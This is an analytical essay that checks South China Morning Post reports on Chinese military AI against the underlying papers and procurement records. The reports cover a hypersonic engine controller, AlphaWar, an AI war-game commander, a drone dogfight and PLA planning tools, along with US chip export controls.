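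According to the paper's abstract, which Pekingnology reproduced, the new version ran more than 6.7 times as fast without losing accuracy, and no run took longer than 25 milliseconds. A controller could therefore update its picture of the engine 40 times a second, and a vehicle at Mach 7 would travel about 50 metres between updates. Chen wrote that the calculation had previously taken "seconds". But 6.7 times 25 milliseconds is about 170 milliseconds, so he either exaggerated or used a slower baseline from elsewhere in the paper.

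The abstract mentions tests on a controller but no aircraft. The researchers ended their paper by warning that they had modelled only the combustion chamber, and that use in a hypersonic vehicle would require further work on the air intake, shock waves and data. Chen quoted the warning only in the 17th paragraph, by Wang's count, and left out the part about the combustion chamber. The warning would have made little sense if the module had already been inside a Mach 7 aircraft. Chen was more open about other gaps, writing that he could not reach the researchers, that it was unclear why they had chosen an Nvidia chip, and that Nvidia had no comment.

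Wang, by contrast, understates the work when he describes it as basically "some mathematical optimizations". The model ran fast enough on a real controller in a laboratory test, which is a useful step towards a better engine.

The defence publisher Shephard Media repeated Chen's version in *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance*, but attributed the use of the module to the team's paper. A reader would have taken Chen's description for the researchers' claim.

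### Chip controls

By 2024 the United States was restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. According to the South China Morning Post story, the TX2i had about one-fiftieth of the computing power of the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. The module cost a few hundred dollars and was easy to buy online, and Chen wrote that it was not subject to US export controls. If it can run an engine model in real time, limits on the best chips won't keep that kind of calculation out of a missile, and they were never likely to, because an onboard controller needs so little computing power.

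This does not mean that the controls had failed. Designing a hypersonic vehicle takes much more computing than controlling its engine, because engineers have to simulate the air around it in detail. Washington had already acted against that kind of work in April 2021, when it put the Chinese chip designer Phytium and six other supercomputing companies and laboratories on an export blacklist, according to an article carried by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). A blacklist restricts the buyer, whatever the chip, so a module that anyone can order online may still be illegal to sell to a particular weapons institute. Enforcing that is difficult even for supercomputers, because the same chips can be used in a commercial data centre, and it must be harder still for a cheap industrial part.

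Chen's story is also weak evidence of whether Chinese weapons depend on American chips. He noted that hypersonic weapons can run on different types of chip. Procurement records are better evidence because they show what the military is trying to buy. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters investigation that found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's chips, although Reuters could not verify every tender.

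In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told the commission advising Congress on China that the chip controls were sensible but would need updating as China found workarounds. The TX2i is a poor example of a workaround if, as Chen reported, the controls did not cover it.

### Wang's case against the newspaper

Wang's 2025 review covers nine SCMP science stories, including Chen's on the Nvidia module. In February 2023 Wang was deputy director of the Centre for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, according to the note above Wang and Yu's *Baidu’s Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He says the review was his own work and unpaid. He also calls the SCMP the most essential global source of news on China. One of his complaints, that the newspaper makes Chinese science look like a threat, is political,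 but readers can check his comparisons without accepting it because he posted the Chinese papers.

He mainly objects that the newspaper takes a single Chinese paper, sometimes from a weak journal, asks no outside expert about it and presents early work as a finished weapon. It also does not link to the paper, which most English-speaking readers could not find in CNKI on their own.

Wang's longest example is a March 2025 story about a device for cutting undersea cables. The SCMP reported that China had unveiled a tool that could work 4,000 metres down and "could reset the world order". Its engineers had used it to cut an armoured cable 60 millimetres thick in a tank. Wang writes that the story misled Bloomberg and CNN, among others, and that a scholar at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, took the "very public unveiling" for a message from Beijing. The paper had already been in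 a subscription database for a month. Kania also suspected a signal in 2018, but that case involved an interview with an English-language newspaper, which is a much likelier way to send one.

The F-22 story of April 2024 is a clearer case of a simulation presented as a capability. The newspaper announced in its headline that Chinese scientists had increased the American stealth fighter's radar signature 60,000 times. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University had written an algorithm that divides beams and power among a network of radars, taking account of how a stealthy target looks from different angles. They tested it in 100 simulated runs. Wang could not find "F-22" or the figure of 60,000 in their paper. The newspaper gave the F-22's signature as 1 square centimetre and said the method made it look like an aircraft with a signature of 6 square metres, so the figure probably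 comes from dividing the second number by the first.

Wang is less reliable on technical details. He ridicules the cable cutter for a "fuel tank" of 450 millilitres, but the device is electric and the oil inside it balances the water pressure. He also doubts that a water cannon in another story deserved the label "AI-controlled", because it only corrected its aim using a camera and motion sensors. The designers used back propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, so the label is loose but defensible. His better point is that the designers tested the cannon on the ground, beside what looks like a small river, while the newspaper wrote about changing the game in the South China Sea.

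The newspaper's record on corrections is mixed. Besides the Baidu correction, it rewrote the headline and opening of an August 2024 story that had credited Huawei with a widely used method of encoding data. It also sought comment, at least from companies, more often than Wang's general description suggests. The Baidu story quoted an outside computer scientist, but he was anonymous and talked about the *Terminator* films rather than Sun's paper. Wang's review includes no reply from Chen or the newspaper, and he does not mention asking for one.

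Wang names no reporters, saying only that most of the stories came from "a tiny group". Chen wrote the Nvidia story, but whether he wrote the stories on the cable cutter and the F-22 is unconfirmed, so those stories are evidence about the newspaper's standards rather than his.

Another newsletter, China in Space, found the same fault in an SCMP story about plans to arm China's space station with "self-defence bots". According to its article *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?*, the story came from a 90-minute public talk in which a researcher briefly speculated about small robots that could push away an approaching spacecraft. The Indian broadcaster WION then accused China of violating the Outer Space Treaty.

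Analysts in Washington have continued to cite both Chen and Wang, a critic of Chen's newspaper. In his testimony, Stokes cited Chen's artillery story as evidence that the PLA was testing AI for targeting, and Wang's newsletter for an explanation of the PLA's official goals.

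## Reports of AI in command: war games, dogfights and battle planning

The PLA laboratory in the Baidu story hoped to build software that could predict an enemy's next move. In three other stories, the SCMP described AI that made the decisions itself. One system played a war game, another commanded a simulated campaign and a third flew a drone in a dogfight. Chen wrote the two stories about war games. It is unconfirmed whether he wrote the dogfight story, though he has covered the same research centre under his own name.

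### AlphaWar and the Turing test

In February 2023, Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* described AlphaWar, a program that plays simulated battles. Experienced military strategists had played with or against it for many rounds without realizing it was a machine. Its developers, a team under Huang Kaiqi at the Institute of Automation in Beijing, wrote in the journal *Acta Automatica Sinica* that it had passed the Turing test. The institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body.

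In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a war game, the judge must decide from the moves alone. A program can pass by playing like a person without playing well, and a mediocre one might pass more easily than one that always won. Human-like play is still useful in training, because officers need to practise against an opponent who behaves like a real one.

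The paper behind the story, *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), is a survey of the whole field. It reports in one sentence that AlphaWar passed a Turing test in 2020 while playing against "professional-level players" (专业级选手). It does not state how many players took part, how many games they played or whether anyone had told them that an opponent might be a machine. The last detail matters because players with no reason to suspect a machine would be unlikely to notice one.

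"Players" may not mean "military strategists" either. China has held war-gaming contests since 2017, and *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) notes that thousands of civilian and military students compete every year. The judges may have been officers or civilians who were good at the game. Chen could not ask Huang's team, which was unreachable according to a TimesNews (2023) summary of his story.

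According to the same summary, it is uncertain why the result took more than two years to become public. Much of the delay came from the journal, which received the paper in June 2021 and accepted it that September but did not publish it until 2023. Chen's readers therefore got a three-year-old result from a survey written in 2021, and the field had moved quickly since.

The survey is more informative about why war games are hard for AI. A Go player makes about 150 decisions in a game and sees the whole board, while a war-gamer makes thousands and sees only part of the map. The two sides are also unequal. In a typical fight over a piece of ground, the red side has better reconnaissance and the blue side has more tanks. AlphaWar learned partly from examples and partly by playing against itself. Self-play works best when the sides are evenly matched, because otherwise the weaker one may lose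 too often to learn much. Dice also affect the result of every attack, and a destroyed unit does not return, so a sensible decision can end in disaster. This makes it hard for a program to learn which decisions were sensible. Yin and colleagues knew of no published solution to either the inequality or the randomness.

At a test tournament, players and experts scored AlphaWar and the top-ranked human on their use of weapons and terrain, coordination between units, strategy and reaction speed. Chen prominently reported that the program trailed the best humans in coordination and weapons use. TimesNews added that AlphaWar could devise better strategies than people. The survey says only that programs of this type have the potential to overtake professional players, and it concludes that existing methods were still some way from a breakthrough against humans.

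*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* later cited AlphaWar as an example of the PLA's "emerging capabilities". A civilian institute's survey is not evidence that the PLA uses AlphaWar, though the PLA is certainly interested in such programs. AlphaWar is unusually open for a subject of Chen's reporting. The institute runs a public website where programs and people can play each other, and the survey links to the site's war-game rankings.

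### An AI commander for simulated wars

The second war-game story does come from inside the PLA. Chen's June 2024 article, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, describes a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. A team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing had described it that May in a peer-reviewed journal. Chen calls the journal *Common Control & Simulation*, presumably a slip for *Command Control & Simulation*, which also published the paper behind the Baidu story. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* repeats the slip, so its writer probably had not looked up the paper.

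The PLA uses simulations to test its plans for a war over Taiwan or in the South China Sea, and someone has to make decisions when a plan goes wrong during a simulation. Senior commanders are too few and too busy to sit through a large number of runs, so Jia's team's program stands in for them.

CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a reworded copy of the whole story, explains how the AI commander decides. People under pressure have no time to work out the best plan, so they remember a similar situation and settle for a workable plan. The program does the same, drawing on a store of past cases. To imitate forgetting, the team capped the size of this store, and the program discards some cases when the store is full. The program starts with the personality of a calm, experienced strategist, which the researchers can adjust.

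Chen wrote that the AI commander mirrors human commanders, "even their flaws". The flaws he describes are forgetting and settling for a satisfactory plan. Those are real human limits, but many programs also delete old data to save space. A commander that never decides in anger or panic also lacks some of the human faults that lose battles. To show that the program resembles a real general, the team would have to give both the same simulated battle and compare their decisions. Chen mentions no such comparison.

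Chen explains the "cage" by the rule that the Communist Party commands the army. Only the Party's Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA, so an AI may not. The rule is real and important, but "cage" suggests a program that could lead troops if released. Jia's team designed the program to give orders to simulated units. "Human-out-of-the-loop" here means that the simulation can run repeatedly without an officer at the keyboard. The phrase is also alarming because, in debates about autonomous weapons, it describes a machine that attacks without human approval.

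The "world's first" claim rests on a comparison by Jia's team, who wrote that the US Army's AI serves only as a commander's "virtual staff" and that the US Air Force's AI pilots play no part in headquarters decisions. From this Chen concludes that no publicly reported military AI had held a higher position. That may be true of recent research, but in the 1980s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built war games in which programs played the Soviet and American leaderships, with versions that differed in temperament. Those programs followed written rules, whereas Jia's learns from its victories and defeats, so its method may be new.

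The story also changed as other outlets retold it. The Post's version compares two Chinese generals, the daring Peng Dehuai and the cautious Lin Biao, apparently to illustrate how much commanders differ. EurAsian Times wrote that the program has "various avatars" that mimic such generals, but nothing in the fuller copy of the story supports that.

### A dogfight between two drones

The third story, the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* (2023), described a test with real aircraft by the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute in Sichuan. The centre's team had published a paper on the test that February in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, a peer-reviewed journal. The flight took place before October 2022, when the team submitted the paper.

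Both aircraft were small fixed-wing drones. An AI flew one from an onboard computer, and a human pilot on the ground flew the other by remote control. The human moved first, but the AI got behind him and stayed there. He dived, hoping the AI would crash while following him, but it waited for him to pull up. He then tried a "rolling scissors", in which a pilot suddenly slows and changes course to make the pursuer overshoot. After about 90 seconds, the team ended the fight because he could not get away.

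This was a field trial, which is harder than a simulation. The researchers pointed out that a small aircraft carries little computing power, real air is less predictable than a mathematical model, and a mistake can destroy the aircraft. The AI ran on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, closely related to the module in Chen's hypersonic story, and made 1,000 decisions a second. Chen had earlier reported on a system from the same centre that trained combat drones for dogfights, supposedly 5,000 times faster than its American counterpart. The centre's progress from training software to a flight is good evidence that its research was advancing.

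The result is weaker evidence about whether AI can beat fighter pilots. The researchers argued that a machine does not black out in a tight turn or worry about getting hurt, but the AI's human opponent was on the ground and did not face those problems either. He was at a disadvantage because a remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft move and usually has a poorer view than he would from a cockpit. The newspaper described only one fight, which the AI won without firing anything, by holding a position from which a fighter could shoot.

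The AI used data "from the ground" as well as from its own sensors. If that data included the other drone's exact position, the AI had information that an aircraft over enemy territory could not rely on getting. The centre has since worked on this problem. *Autonomous decision-making in close-range game under imperfect information for unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with drones that lack full information about their opponent. One of its co-authors, Jiangtao Huang of the same centre, is probably the "Huang Juntao" whom the SCMP named as leader of the 2023 project.

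Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* called the test the first of its kind. The SCMP compared it with a December 2022 test in which an AI flew a full-size American F-16 in practice combat, but with a human pilot on board to supervise and only computer-generated opponents. The Chinese team had a real opponent but used much smaller aircraft. In 2023, an American team's AI flew a full-size fighter jet against a human pilot, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI agents go nose-to-nose with human pilots in real-world dogfight*.

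The importance of dogfights is also debatable. The Chinese researchers expected 25 to 40 per cent of future air combat to take place at close range, because stealth and jamming make it harder to hit an aircraft from far away. EurAsian Times' *Drones Dogfight, As China's AI-Controlled UAV Outsmarts, Outflanks Human-Operated UAV* contrasted this with a US Air Force study of more than 1,450 air engagements since 1965, which found that long-range missiles and sensors had made dogfights much rarer. A year later, in its article on the AI commander, the same website wrote that there was no sign that China had tested air-combat AI outside a simulator, which seems to contradict its earlier report.

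### A scenario generator and a battalion adviser

Two newer reports deal with software that helps people plan. The first was not exclusive to the SCMP, as Global Times carried the news on 16 May 2025 in *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator*. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its large language models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours, Reuters reported.

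That would make the system 3,600 times as fast. But a planning team that got through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would spend about 17 seconds on each, so unless the team was enormous, the task cannot have been planning in the usual sense. A program that varies the weather, terrain and forces in an exercise could still save instructors a lot of work.

The second report, from April 2026, came from the SCMP, but it is unconfirmed whether Chen or a colleague wrote it. 1001RSS's *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* reproduces the opening, which describes an AI agent that sits beside a battalion commander during an amphibious assault. The assault was simulated, although the headline describes a deployment. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than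 experienced commanders and was more than 90 per cent accurate in identifying relevant information.

Neither figure shows that it made better decisions. If "43 per cent faster" means 43 per cent less time, a ten-minute decision would take just under six minutes, which would be valuable on a beach under fire if the decision was sound. The accuracy figure is for sorting reports, not for choosing what to do. An error rate of up to one in ten might be harmless or disastrous, depending on which reports the software got wrong. As described, the adviser is a decision-support system like the one Chen reported for submarines in 2018. There are more figures for this one, but still no evidence that units use it.

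### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement notices are a better guide to what the PLA wants than journal papers, which show what researchers can offer. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They looked at AI for command, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

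The requests included decision-support systems, so Chen's stories about AI for commanders reflect something the PLA is trying to buy. Its interest in surveillance and targeting also fits his many stories about sensors, satellites and radar. But many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. That is enough time to adapt existing software or build a prototype, but hardly enough to develop and test a system that a commander could rely on in battle. Even a detailed request does not show that anyone delivered the product.

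Contracts are stronger evidence. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces, and that some pilot projects were under way. Over six months, dozens of documents on a PLA procurement platform specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a tiny share of the platform's notices, which number around 25,000 a day, or several million in six months. But most of the others presumably had nothing to do with AI, and the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive projects. The findings make the Xi'an generator look less like an isolated experiment, although they do not confirm its speed.

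Reuters also described a white paper from Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to military vehicles. The company said that its technology could quickly find targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to act on them. Such a system would combine several themes of Chen's reporting, but Landship published the paper to promote its services and had reason to exaggerate.

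These reports don't establish how much AI the PLA actually uses. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, outsiders lack the systematic and reliable information to measure this. The clearest uses it found were in areas such as uncrewed vehicles. PLA researchers expected AI in battlefield command to come next, but only in the distant future.

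### The PLA's own doubts

The PLA's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has repeatedly said that AI cannot replace commanders. In a New Year's Eve article quoted by DT Next, it argued that AI works within limits set by its algorithms and often lacks originality, while a human can respond to surprises and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. It preferred a division of labour in which "humans plan and AI executes".

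The research does not follow that division. The AI commander and the Xi'an generator both do part of the planning, and the battalion adviser helps a human do it. The formula protects commanders from replacement but does little to limit autonomous weapons, because a drone that picks out and shoots a soldier could count as executing somebody's plan. In his story on the AI commander, Chen noted that drones and robotic dogs were gaining more freedom to move and fire even as humans kept command at headquarters.

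The newspaper's objection about originality may weaken as AI improves, but the political objection will remain, because an AI that could mobilize troops would threaten the Party's control of the army however well it fought. Trust is also a problem, because an officer who cannot see why a program recommends an attack has to follow the advice without understanding it or ignore it. In *Breaking the black box*, Chen reported that researchers in Xi'an were creating an air-combat AI that could explain its decisions to humans, something that both the Chinese and American militaries had found difficult.

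Xi Jinping is meanwhile pushing the PLA towards AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, call intelligentization one of his top priorities and link it to the goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. Loosley (2026), in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*, passed on an April 2026 SCMP report to a mailing list. The report described a PLA newspaper commentary that drew on the war in Iran and called the adoption of AI "inevitable". This does not contradict the New Year's Eve article, because an army can adopt AI widely and still leave the decisions to people. But Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the newspaper may no longer be able to keep its promise.

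The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, which gives it a particular reason to rely on simulations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China is substituting AI war games and predictive models for combat experience, and that relying on AI in command carries serious risks. Jia's AI commander illustrates one of these risks. It makes decisions by recalling similar cases, but nearly all the cases that today's PLA officers could supply come from exercises and other simulations. A program that learns from those cases may become very good at winning simulated wars without anyone knowing how it would perform in a real one.
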